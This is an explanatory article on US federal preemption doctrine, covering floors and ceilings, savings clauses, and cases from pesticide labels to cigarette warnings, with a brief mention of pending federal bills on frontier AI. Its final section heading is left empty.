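# Federal preemption: how minimal national standards can block stronger state rules, from cigarette labels to frontier AI

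## How federal law displaces state law

Federal preemption is the United States legal doctrine by which a federal law displaces a state or local law on the same matter. It comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them even where state law differs. The doctrine affects most large industries, including banking, air travel, medicines, cars and tobacco. The legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum called it "almost certainly the most frequently used doctrine of constitutional law in practice" (quoted in Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, *Federal Preemption*, Congressional Research Service, 2023).

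Under the Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict. To decide whether they conflict, courts look for what Congress intended, starting with the words of the statute. So whenever Congress sets a national standard, what it writes or neglects to write also determines how much room states have to regulate. People who favour preemption point to the cost of doing business under many overlapping sets of rules, and they trust expert federal agencies over local juries and city officials. Opponents answer that states can try policies Congress has not adopted, and that citizens have more say in state and local government. The law professor Roderick Hills argues against preemption even if states are not especially good regulators, because their activity forces Congress to regulate more honestly.

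The Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies, not states, so Congress cannot simply order state legislatures to do what it wants. A preemption clause (the part of a statute that lists the state laws it displaces) must therefore give private parties a right or place a restriction on them. Under the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, "no State" may enforce a law related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Although this is worded like a command to the states, the Supreme Court treats it as giving airlines a right to run that part of their business subject only to federal rules.

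### Express and implied preemption

In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that federal law displaces state law. A recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), about the weedkiller Roundup. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves every pesticide label before sale. It approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning after repeatedly concluding that the active ingredient, glyphosate, is not likely to cause cancer. John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. He persuaded a Missouri jury that the label should have carried a warning. But the federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Court held by seven votes to two that this clause defeated his claim.

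Even where no preemption clause covers a state law, courts may infer that Congress meant to displace it. They call this implied preemption, and it comes in several forms.

Field preemption occurs when Congress has taken over a whole subject, which bars even state laws that support the federal rules. Federal law requires non-citizens to carry registration papers, and Arizona made it a state crime to break that rule. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck the Arizona law down because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration. Field preemption displaces so much state law that the Court is wary of finding it, and has refused to infer it merely because federal regulation is long and detailed. The Court has also defined some fields narrowly. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Court let California hold up new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied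 about the disposal of spent fuel, reasoning that the state's concern was economic.

Conflict preemption applies when a particular state rule clashes with a particular federal one, even if federal law does not occupy the whole field. The clearest conflict is one where a company cannot obey both rules. The Court has illustrated this with an imaginary federal law against selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law against selling those with less than 8%, which together would make every avocado illegal to sell. Real cases are seldom so clear. Federal law requires makers of generic drugs to copy the brand-name drug's label, so the Court held in 2011 and 2013 that patients could not sue them under state law for failing to add a warning. It did so even though the makers could have asked the federal regulator for a new label or stopped selling the drug. In 2009 the Court had allowed such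 a suit against a brand-name maker, because brand-name makers can strengthen a label on their own.

In the other, looser version of conflict, a company could obey both laws, but the state law stands as an obstacle to what Congress or a federal agency was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a plaintiff argued under state law that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice among several restraints, hoping to lower costs and let the public get used to airbags, and the Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would defeat that plan. Eleven years later it allowed a similar suit over a rear seatbelt, because giving carmakers a choice in that case was not an important federal objective. Judges have no obvious way to tell an important objective from an incidental one. Adkins and colleagues report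 that Justice Thomas, later joined by Justice Gorsuch, wanted the Court to abandon this branch of the doctrine, though theirs was a minority view as of 2023.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal standard is a floor if states may exceed it and a ceiling if they may not. The federal minimum wage, for example, is a floor because states may set a higher one.

The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, which means states may set a higher one. If a state sets its minimum at $15, an employer there owes its workers $15, and paying that satisfies both federal and state law. In a state with no minimum wage of its own, $7.25 still protects the workers whom federal law covers.

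Now suppose that Congress had added a sentence forbidding states to impose wage rules "different from or in addition to" the federal one. The state's $15 rule would be displaced because it adds to the federal requirement, and a worker paid $7.25 could no longer claim the missing $7.75. It would not matter that employers could comply with both rules by paying $15. As Adkins and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court reads clauses with this sort of wording to displace state requirements even where a company can obey both. A state rule that repeated the $7.25 minimum would have a good chance of surviving, because it would require nothing extra. Employers could still choose to pay $15, since a ceiling limits only what states may require.

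The minimum wage is $7.25 in both versions, and nothing changes for workers in states that had never gone above it. The added sentence affects only the states that had required more. It turns a modest national minimum into the most that any state may require until Congress takes up the subject again. How demanding a federal standard is and whether states may exceed it are thus separate choices, and a bill's supporters can easily advertise the first while saying little about the second.

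A single statute can preserve some state powers and block others. Under the pesticide law in Durnell's case, states may regulate the sale and use of a federally registered product, and the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that a state could even ban one. But a state may not require a different label. Missouri could therefore ban the sale of Roundup, but it could not make Monsanto print a cancer warning on the bottle.

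### Why a damages verdict can work like a regulation

Durnell's case was a tort claim, meaning a suit for damages for a wrong such as negligence or a failure to warn of a danger. It did not involve a Missouri labelling statute. The duties behind tort claims come largely from the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached those duties. On its face, a verdict orders one company to pay one injured person, so it is less clear than with a statute why a federal law about labelling *requirements* should apply.

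A jury that awards money because a label lacked a warning has found that the label should have had one. Every other customer with the same illness can bring the same suit, and the company will keep paying until it changes the label, changes the product or stops selling it. By July 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion, and some 65,000 more were pending in state courts. Few regulators can impose penalties that large. Monsanto has also phased out glyphosate in its Roundup products for home use. The Court noted the change without giving a reason for it, but the litigation is an obvious possible reason.

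This kind of reasoning underlies the Court's settled position, dating from a 1992 cigarette case, that "requirements" in a preemption clause ordinarily include tort duties. Durnell also argued, as a fallback, that Missouri law required nothing extra, since the federal statute also requires manufacturers to give adequate warnings. The majority replied that this compared the two laws too generally, because the agency had decided which warnings were adequate and a cancer warning was not among them. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented and agreed with Durnell on this point.

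Unlike a regulation, a damages award also compensates the injured person. The Court has sometimes given this difference great weight. In 1984 it upheld punitive damages against a nuclear laboratory over an employee's contamination with plutonium, although nuclear safety is a federal field and the award would influence how laboratories handled plutonium. Congress had created no federal remedy for people hurt in nuclear accidents, and the justices found it "difficult to believe" that it had meant to leave them with none. So when preemption does reach tort claims, it can remove both a safety rule and a source of compensation, and the federal statute may replace only the rule.

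### Savings clauses

Congress can also preserve certain state laws through a savings clause. Some savings clauses provide that nothing in the federal act preempts a particular class of state law. Others preserve any state law that is not "inconsistent" with the act, and a few of these add that a law giving consumers greater protection does not count as inconsistent, which establishes the federal standard as a minimum about as clearly as Congress can. Another common form provides that complying with federal rules does not relieve a company of liability under state law.

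These clauses can save a claim that would otherwise fail. A 1994 federal statute bars state laws "related to" the prices, routes and services of trucking, but preserves the states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, decided in May 2026, an injured truck driver accused a freight broker of negligence in hiring the carrier whose truck hit him. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the preemption clause covered his claim, and held unanimously that the safety exception saved it (Steptoe & Johnson, *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers*). They rejected the objection, raised by the broker and the federal government, that such a broad exception would nullify the preemption clause (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *SCOTUS*, 2026).

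Drafters cannot rely on a savings clause alone to protect state law, however. The car safety statute in *Geier* had one, which said that meeting federal standards did not exempt anyone from liability at common law. The Court accepted that this kept the airbag suit outside the statute's express preemption clause, but held that the suit was impliedly preempted because it was an obstacle to the federal plan. Much depends on the exact wording, and Adkins and colleagues quote a practitioner who says this body of law "is not especially well developed".

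### The presumption against preemption

Preemption clauses are often ambiguous, and for decades courts had a rule for resolving doubts in the states' favor. Under the presumption against preemption, which the Supreme Court stated in 1947, judges assume that a federal law leaves intact the states' traditional powers over matters such as health and safety unless Congress's purpose to displace them is "clear and manifest". In a 2005 pesticide case, the Court said that even if a manufacturer's reading of a preemption clause were just as plausible as one that spared state law, judges would have a duty to choose the latter. But the justices never applied the presumption consistently, and several of their major preemption rulings, including *Geier*, do not mention it.

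The U.S. Supreme Court retreated from the presumption against preemption in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin Cal. Tax-Free Trust* (2016). Puerto Rico had passed a law to let its public utilities restructure their debts. The federal Bankruptcy Code preempts state laws of that kind and provides a federal procedure for insolvent municipalities, but Congress had closed that procedure to Puerto Rico's municipalities. The territory argued that if it could not use the federal procedure, the preemption clause should not bind it either. The Court rejected that argument by five votes to two, so Puerto Rico could use neither the federal procedure nor its own law. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that because the statute had an express preemption clause, "we do not invoke any presumption against pre-emption", and that the clause's plain wording was the best evidence of what Congress wanted.

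vLex's *Ensuring That The Presumption Against Express Preemption Stays Dead*, a blog post written from the point of view of companies defending such suits, welcomed the decision as the end of the presumption wherever Congress has written an express clause. Several federal appeals courts have read it that way too. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has not: it reasons that the Puerto Rico case did not concern an area that states have historically regulated, and it continues to apply the presumption in areas that they have. In March 2026 a business group, the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (2026), was still telling the Supreme Court, in a brief supporting Monsanto, that courts are confused on the point. For a state with a law to defend, the prudent assumption is that a doubtful phrase in a new preemption clause will no longer automatically get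 the benefit of the doubt.

States have passed safety laws for developers of frontier AI models, which are the models that use the most computing power, and Congress is considering bills that would displace those laws. The wording of these bills is still changing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the sponsors of one House bill, the FRONTIER Act, began in July 2026 with a bar on "new substantive obligations" from the states in three areas, and in November one of them published a summary that would turn the bar into a floor, a minimum that states could exceed.

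## How a preemption clause's wording sets a floor or a ceiling

Congress has written both floors and ceilings into federal law for decades, often in a clause of only a sentence or two. The table compares how four such clauses affect state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

| Federal law | Operative words | What a stricter state law meets |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (medical records) | "Contrary" state law gives way unless it is "more stringent" | It survives |
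| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (financial records) | State law is "not inconsistent" if its protection is "greater" | It survives, but a federal agency determines whether the protection is greater |
| ERISA (employee benefits) | Federal law supersedes state laws that "relate to" a benefit plan | It falls unless an exception covers it, even if no federal rule deals with the point |
| FIFRA (pesticides) | No state labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones | It falls if it concerns the label and survives if it concerns sale or use |

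### Privacy laws that let states go further

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the basis for federal rules on what hospitals and insurers may do with patients' records. The preemption provision, in eCFR's *Preemption of State Law*, starts out much like a ceiling, because federal standards displace any "contrary" state law. The test for whether a state law is contrary is the same one courts use for conflict preemption. But an exception saves state privacy laws that are "more stringent". Under the rule, a state law qualifies if, for example, it forbids a disclosure that federal law would allow, gives patients more access to their own records, or requires hospitals to keep more detailed accounts of who has seen them. Any other law that gives the patient greater privacy also qualifies.

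Without a definition, people could disagree about which of two laws is stricter. For example, a state law that made hospitals share records with more people would add to the hospitals' duties but weaken patients' privacy. Under HIPAA's definition, the stricter law is the one that better protects the patient. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the example of a state law protecting information about HIV patients, which prevails over the federal rule even if the two conflict. The state does not have to ask HHS first in that case, but it does for some other exceptions, such as a law needed to prevent health care fraud. The federal standard then stays in effect until HHS decides.

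The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which governs how banks and other financial firms share customers' information, achieves a similar result with shorter wording. As codified, the act displaces only "inconsistent" state laws, and a state law is not inconsistent if it gives anyone greater protection than the act does. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determines whether the protection is greater, a job Congress transferred to it from the Federal Trade Commission in 2010. A state that relies on this floor therefore depends to some extent on a federal agency's judgement.

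A state law that meets the floor in one federal statute may still conflict with a ceiling in another. *Relationship of GLBA to State Privacy, Data Breach, and Insurance Laws* (Pepper, Ross and Diamond, 2023) compares the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act with state laws, including California's financial privacy act. California requires banks to get a customer's consent before sharing data with unaffiliated companies, while Gramm-Leach-Bliley requires only that customers get a chance to object. Because the federal requirement is a floor, it allows California's stricter rule. California also let customers object when a bank shared their data with its own affiliates. But Gramm-Leach-Bliley leaves the older Fair Credit Reporting Act in place, and that act restricts state rules on sharing between affiliates. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act preempted part of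 California's affiliate rule.

### A weak federal standard with a long reach

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers the pension and health plans that private employers offer. It supersedes "any and all State laws" that "relate to" such a plan. Because this wording does not depend on whether state or federal law is more protective, a state law can be preempted even if it is better for workers.

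*Shaw v. Delta Air Lines* (1983) concerned two New York laws. The state's human rights law barred employers from discriminating on the basis of pregnancy in benefit plans, and another law required sick pay for employees who could not work because of pregnancy. ERISA did not require employers to provide any particular benefit and did not itself prohibit discrimination in benefits, according to the case summary on the legal database Justia. Congress banned pregnancy discrimination in a separate 1978 statute, but the dispute included the period before that ban took effect. The Supreme Court held that ERISA displaced the human rights law, as applied to benefit plans, insofar as it prohibited practices that federal law allowed. New York could still require sick pay through plans that employers kept only to comply with state disability laws, because ERISA exempts such plans.

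So for a time federal law took away a protection that New York had given pregnant workers and put nothing in its place. *Shaw* shows that federal law can displace state law without supplying a standard of its own, though *Null Preemption* (2010) points out that courts and scholars tend to assume some federal standard takes over. ERISA imposed duties on the people who manage plans and their money, but as the Justice Department explained in a brief, nothing in it regulated the substance of the benefits. HIPAA's privacy rules, by contrast, are long and detailed, yet a state can still exceed them. How much a federal law requires is therefore a poor guide to how much state law it displaces.

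Even a clause as broad as ERISA's has limits. Almost any law relates to a benefit plan if one follows the connections far enough, but in 1995 the Supreme Court rejected so broad a reading and upheld New York surcharges on hospital bills, even though they affected what plans paid for care. ERISA also has a savings clause that preserves state insurance law. A state can therefore make health insurers cover a particular treatment, including under policies that employers buy for their workers, but the mandate does not apply to a plan if the employer pays workers' medical claims from its own funds.

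Federal pesticide law sets a floor and a ceiling in adjoining subsections of the U.S. Code. The first lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides, as long as they do not permit anything federal law prohibits. The second, headed "Uniformity", bars states from imposing extra labelling requirements, and it defeated John Durnell's suit. A town therefore has more power over the people who spray a pesticide than over what the manufacturer prints on the container. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld a local ordinance that required a permit to spray pesticides from the air. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* explains that the statutory definition of "labeling" includes other written material that accompanies the product, as well as the label on the container. A state therefore could not get around the clause by requiring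 a leaflet in the box.

### Testing a state law by its effect

A state might try to avoid a ceiling by describing its law as a different kind of law. California did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). After an undercover video showed workers abusing cows that could not walk, the state prohibited slaughterhouses from butchering any animal in that condition or selling its meat. Under the more lenient federal rules for pigs, a slaughterhouse could hold a pig that could not walk and process it if an inspection found no disease. The federal meat inspection statute bars states from adding to or changing federal requirements for a slaughterhouse's operations.

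California argued that this clause did not cover its sales ban because the ban dealt with what happened to the meat after slaughter. The Court unanimously disagreed. It wrote that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", since a slaughterhouse that could not sell the meat would have to handle the pigs as California wanted. Otherwise, any state could impose whatever rules it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in any other way.

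The same reasoning helps explain why Missouri may ban Roundup but may not require a cancer warning, although a ban seems more drastic. If the state banned the sale of Roundup *unless* the bottle had a cancer warning, Monsanto could legally keep selling it there only by changing the label, so a court would very probably treat the law as a labelling requirement even though it was written as a rule about sales. The justices drew a similar line in *National Meat* when California pointed to other states' bans on slaughtering horses for food. Those bans keep horses out of the slaughterhouse entirely and do not regulate how it operates.

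How far judges look past a state law's form to its effects depends partly on the federal wording. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) compares the phrases Congress has used. "Relating to" reaches any state law with a connection to the subject. The federal spam statute displaces laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, which Bullock reads as laws that do so on their face. He thinks the phrase in one AI bill, "specifically regulating", falls between the two and would probably lead courts to look at effects. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase, so there is no direct precedent. But courts have tested state laws by their effects under several other statutes, including the Clean Air Act, so clever drafting may not protect a state's law.

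### Why a savings clause may not save a claim

Courts can also find a ceiling that the preemption clause does not state. The Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises Congress, lists setting a regulatory ceiling among the federal goals that a state law may not obstruct. Judges may find such a goal even when a savings clause says that compliance with federal rules does not relieve a company of liability. Three vehicle safety cases show that outcomes can vary even when the savings clauses have very similar wording.

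In *Geier*, the airbag suit that failed despite a savings clause, the Court split five to four, and the majority relied heavily on the history of the federal rule. Regulators had considered requiring airbags in every car and decided against it. They wanted a mix of devices on the road, and they phased in the new equipment, at first requiring automatic protection such as airbags or automatic seatbelts in only 10% of a manufacturer's new cars. A jury that found Honda liable for leaving out an airbag would in effect have imposed the rule that the regulators had rejected. The majority therefore read the savings clause as leaving the ordinary rules of conflict preemption in place.

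Two years later, in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the justices unanimously let a suit go ahead. Rex Sprietsma's wife had died after she fell from a motorboat and the propeller struck her, and he sued the engine's manufacturer, Mercury Marine, for selling it without a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. Mercury Marine argued that this decision ruled out a state-law duty to install one.

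The federal boat safety statute barred states from enforcing a different "law or regulation". The Court read these words to cover statutes and regulations but not tort duties, partly because the savings clause implied that some tort suits would continue. The word "requirements" in the pesticide statute does cover tort duties, though. The Court also found no implied conflict. The Coast Guard had found too little evidence to justify requiring guards on every boat, but it had not concluded that boats were better off without them or that manufacturers ought to have a choice. The Court saw nothing in that decision to stop a jury from finding that a particular engine needed a guard.

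*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked much more like *Geier*. Thanh Williamson died in a collision while wearing a lap belt in a rear seat of a Mazda minivan. Federal rules let manufacturers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat, just as they had let Honda choose among restraints. But the regulators had different reasons for allowing the choice. They had permitted lap belts mainly because they thought requiring shoulder belts in those seats would not be worth the cost, and they had no particular wish for a mix of belts.

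Justice Breyer, who had also written the opinion in *Geier*, held that a judgement about cost was not enough to block the suit. Regulators consider cost in setting almost every standard. If that alone implied a ceiling, nearly every federal minimum would also be a maximum, and agencies could hardly set only a floor.

All three companies had obeyed federal law, and all three plaintiffs could point to a savings clause. The cases differed in why federal officials had declined to demand more, which a court has to work out from the agency's records, often years afterwards. The government's position in court probably also mattered. It told the justices in *Geier* that the suit would interfere with its policy, and in the later two cases that the suits would not. To be sure that tort claims survive, a legislator would therefore do better to rule out implied preemption explicitly than to copy the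 usual sentence about compliance.

### Whether floors and ceilings are mirror images

William Buzbee, then a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007) that floors and ceilings are very different in practice, despite their apparent similarity. He starts from the fact that regulators often get things wrong. They may have poor information, fail to update old rules, or become too close to the industry they oversee. If a federal floor is too low, a state legislature can require more, and a lawsuit can bring out evidence that the regulators never saw. A ceiling shuts out state legislatures and courts. Buzbee calls it a "unitary federal choice" because it leaves the decision to one institution at one time, and he warns that it can freeze regulation even after the facts have changed.

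A floor can also lock in a mistake. If a federal minimum is needlessly strict, no state may relax it, and it will burden consumers everywhere. I think this weakens the contrast between floors and ceilings but doesn't remove it.

When a minimum standard is too strict, the companies that pay for it usually know what it costs them and can lobby Congress or the agency to lower it. People harmed by a weak standard are often scattered, and many will not know what caused their injury. Lawsuits are one of the main ways to find out, and a ceiling that covers tort claims blocks them.

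The case for ceilings is strongest for products sold nationwide. Making 50 versions of a car or a pesticide label is usually too expensive, so a manufacturer may design everything to meet the rules of the strictest large state. California's voters could then in effect set the rules for people in Ohio, who pay the higher price but have no vote in California. A state may also regulate too heavily when its residents get the benefits and companies, workers and customers elsewhere bear most of the costs. The legal scholars Richard Epstein and Michael Greve are prominent defenders of preemption on grounds like these. Companies also value knowing the rules in advance, and Buzbee (2009), in *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity*, accepts that under a floor they often face several lawmakers at once.

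Buzbee wrote in 2007 that federal ceilings had been rare until about then. This seems overstated, at least for labels. In *Durnell*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed similar clauses for several other kinds of product, all passed by Congress well before 2007. The justices explained these clauses in terms of the national market, which may work better if a company can sell its product everywhere with one label. That argument is much weaker for rules about how people use a product in a particular place, because a rule such as a town's permit requirement for aerial spraying doesn't force a company to change its label.

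Durnell raised Buzbee's concern about outdated decisions in his own case, asking what would happen if evidence of harm emerged after the EPA had approved a label. The majority answered that federal law already requires manufacturers to report such evidence, lets anyone petition the EPA to change or cancel a registration, and makes the agency review each registration every 15 years. The EPA reexamined glyphosate after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as a probable carcinogen, and maintained its view that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer. In 2022, a federal appeals court vacated the agency's 2020 decision on glyphosate, so courts can also check the EPA's work. But regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the EPA about cancer, which makes glyphosate a doubtful example of a ceiling preserving a mistake.

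But these safeguards come from the rest of the pesticide statute, not from its preemption clause. The statute gives a specialist agency the power and the duty to revisit its decisions. If Congress enacted the same clause without such an agency, a standard that proved too weak would stay in force until Congress changed it.

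## Cigarette warnings: a mild federal label that barred stronger state duties

In 1965, Congress set a ceiling on cigarette warnings by writing the words of one into a statute and barring states and federal agencies from requiring any other. It gave no agency the job of revising that ceiling. The warning was milder than one a federal agency had ordered a year earlier.

### The rule that Congress replaced

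In January 1964 a committee convened by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking was enough of a hazard to warrant "appropriate remedial action", but left open what the action should be and who should take it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acted first. In June it issued a rule requiring every cigarette pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states also moved to regulate labels and advertising, according to *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the leading US Supreme Court case on the federal label.

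The tobacco industry wanted regulation to come from Congress instead. The historian Sarah Milov told Friedman, for a History.com article, that the companies believed lawmakers would protect their interests. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress writes in *Cigarette Labeling* that they lobbied hard, with brochures on tobacco's contributions to the economy and federal revenue. At Congress's request, the FTC put off enforcing its rule.

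Health organisations also lobbied for a stronger law, and much of the fight concerned how long Congress would take away the FTC's power to require warnings. The Senate bill suspended that power for three years, while the House bill removed it permanently. Paul Rand Dixon, the FTC's chairman, argued that warnings in advertisements would inform the public better than labels alone, but he was willing to accept a three-year pause. The two chambers settled on about four years, and the House approved the compromise by 286 votes to 103.

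The resulting Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act (1965) required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." Its preemption section provided that no other statement about smoking and health "shall be required on any cigarette package", and that none could be required in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes. The Act's stated purposes were to inform the public and to protect commerce from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules.

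Congress had in effect adopted the half of the FTC's rule that covered packs, but with softer wording. It changed "is dangerous" to "may be hazardous" and dropped the references to cancer and death. The Act required the FTC and the health department to report every year on the label's effectiveness and on new research, but they could only recommend changes.

### How the 1969 Act widened the clause

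Under a sunset clause, the 1965 Act's advertising provisions would expire on 1 July 1969 unless Congress renewed them. As that date approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television, and California's senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print as well as on the air.

Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which President Nixon signed in 1970 (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*). It banned broadcast advertising and strengthened the label to "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health". The new label still mentioned neither cancer nor death. The Act also made the FTC wait until July 1971 to act on advertisements, and in 1972 the agency extended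 the warning to print advertisements.

Congress gave the states no such opening. It replaced the expiring provision with a clause that barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" with respect to the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes. The new clause had no expiry date and was much broader than the old one, which had barred only a required "statement". A state ban on cigarette billboards, for example, is a prohibition but doesn't require a statement.

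The Senate's version would have displaced any "State statute or regulation" on cigarette advertising. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills replaced those words with "State law", which can include the judge-made law behind damages suits. This change attracted little attention at the time, and a Senate report described the amendment as having merely "clarified" the 1965 clause.

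### Which of Rose Cipollone's claims survived

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey began smoking in 1942. She and her husband sued three cigarette manufacturers in 1983, and she died of lung cancer in 1984. Cigarette companies had been defending such suits since the 1950s, but this appears to have been the first in which they argued that the federal label law protected them. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, the family's lawyer told the justices that Congress had given the industry the preemption it asked for in 1965, which did not cover damages claims.

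The lower courts disagreed with him and threw out the claims about the companies' advertising and promotion after 1965. A jury hearing the remaining claims found that one manufacturer, Liggett, had failed to warn smokers before 1966 and had broken promises made in its advertising. But it found that Cipollone had knowingly taken a risk and was 80% responsible for her illness, so her estate received nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for the broken promises. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, he had died too, and their son had taken over the case.

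Seven justices agreed that the 1965 clause did not block any damages suits. It barred legislatures and agencies from requiring particular warnings, and a general duty to warn customers of danger does not require particular words. Justices Scalia and Thomas dissented on this point because they thought a duty to give some warning about smoking was plainly a duty to make a "statement relating to smoking and health".

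The 1969 clause split the Court three ways. Justice Stevens and three colleagues held that it blocked some claims but not others. Justice Blackmun and two colleagues would have let all the claims go ahead, while Justices Scalia and Thomas would have blocked them all. No group had a majority, so the Stevens group's view determined the outcome of each claim.

| Claim about the companies' conduct after the 1969 Act | Outcome | Vote |
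|---|---|---|
| Advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | Preempted | 6 to 3 |
| Advertising neutralised the federal warning | Preempted | 6 to 3 |
| Companies were negligent in testing, research or other conduct unrelated to advertising | Survived | 7 to 2 |
| A company broke an express promise about its cigarettes | Survived | 7 to 2 |
| Companies lied about or concealed important facts | Survived | 7 to 2 |
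| Companies conspired to mislead the public about health risks | Survived | 7 to 2 |

Stevens reached these results by going through the clause phrase by phrase and asking whether the duty behind each claim matched every part of it. A duty to put more warnings in advertisements matched, and so did a duty not to undercut the federal warning with cheerful advertising, which he regarded as the same duty stated in reverse.

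The clause did not preempt the duty to keep a promise, because that duty was not "imposed under State law". Stevens reasoned that a manufacturer that promised to pay a smoker's medical bills had imposed the duty on itself. The concealment claim survived insofar as the companies could have disclosed the facts outside advertising or promotion. For example, he wrote, the clause would not preempt a state law requiring them to report facts about smoking and health to a government agency.

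The Court did not have to decide whether smokers could sue over cigarette design, because the lower courts had rejected that claim on other grounds. But the companies conceded that the clause did not generally bar suits over manufacturing defects or the failure to use a demonstrably safer design.

### Why "requirement" included damages suits

Six justices, the four in the plurality plus Scalia and Thomas, agreed that a damages suit, like a statute, could impose a "requirement or prohibition". Stevens started with the ordinary meaning of the words. He reasoned that a tort claim depends on a legal duty that the defendant has broken, and that it is hard to describe a legal duty without calling it a requirement or a prohibition. He also quoted an earlier labour case that called damages "a potent method of governing conduct".

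He also relied on changes to the text. Congress had replaced a narrow word, "statement", with two broad ones, and had dropped the Senate's reference to statutes and regulations. Those changes would have achieved very little if the new clause meant the same as the old one.

Blackmun replied that damages, unlike regulation, do not require a company to change its label. A company that loses a suit can pay the damages and change nothing, or it can warn people through leaflets and public education. He pointed out that the Senate report listed the kinds of state action the new clause would cover, including statutes, administrative actions and local ordinances, but did not mention damages suits. He also noted that the federal Act gave injured smokers nothing in place of the claims they would lose. Its criminal penalty was a fine of at most $10,000, none of which went to smokers.

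Blackmun probably had the stronger argument about what Congress intended in 1969. Even Stevens accepted that parts of the record suggested Congress was mainly concerned with statutes and regulations. But the wording Congress enacted could be read more broadly, and six justices read it that way. Later cases such as *Durnell* followed their reading.

Stevens had more trouble explaining why the fraud claim survived when the failure-to-warn claim did not. He said that the duty not to deceive was a general one, not specific to smoking and health. Blackmun and Scalia both objected that the duty to warn customers about dangerous products is just as general. Blackmun concluded that both claims should survive, and Scalia that neither should.

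Stevens conceded that each position had "some conceptual attraction", but defended his reading on practical grounds. He argued that treating the duty to warn as too general to count would make the 1969 amendment almost meaningless. States might also disagree about how much warning is enough, whereas a rule against fraud requires the same thing everywhere, that statements not be false. Scalia doubted that states would all agree on whether an advertisement featuring a glamorous young smoker with white teeth was a misrepresentation. Stevens's argument is weaker for images like this than for explicit false statements.

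### Advertising near schools and "light" cigarettes

The next major case concerned state regulations rather than a damages suit. In 1999 the attorney general of Massachusetts restricted tobacco advertising to reduce smoking by minors. The rules barred most outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground and required advertisements inside shops to be at least five feet above the floor, according to PastPaperHero's study guide *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*.

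The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the 1969 clause preempted these rules for cigarettes, even though they governed where advertisements could appear and not what they said. The clause did not cover cigars or smokeless tobacco, but the Court struck down the advertising rules for those products on free speech grounds. It upheld Massachusetts's restrictions on where shops could place the tobacco products themselves, including cigarettes, as Tobacco Control Laws explains in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*.

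Seven years later the Court returned to the difference between failing to warn and deceiving. Three smokers in Maine accused Philip Morris of presenting its "light" cigarettes as less harmful than they were, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules state law not preempted in light cigarettes case* (2008). They alleged that the company knew smokers would take in as much tar and nicotine from light cigarettes as from regular ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good*.

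In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court let the suit go ahead by five votes to four. It held that the words "based on smoking and health" describe the state's rule itself, not the way a plaintiff applies it. Maine's rule against deception was therefore not based on smoking and health, even though the alleged lie concerned a health risk. Stevens wrote the opinions in both this case and *Cipollone*, where only four justices had supported his view and Scalia had argued for the opposite approach.

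Together, *Cipollone* and *Altria* gave cigarette companies a reason to say little about health. A company that printed the federal warning and said nothing more was largely safe from claims that its advertising should have warned people better, but one that offered false reassurance could still be sued. The clause let states punish lies but took away most of their power to make companies tell smokers more than Congress required.

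### What the 2009 Act returned to the states

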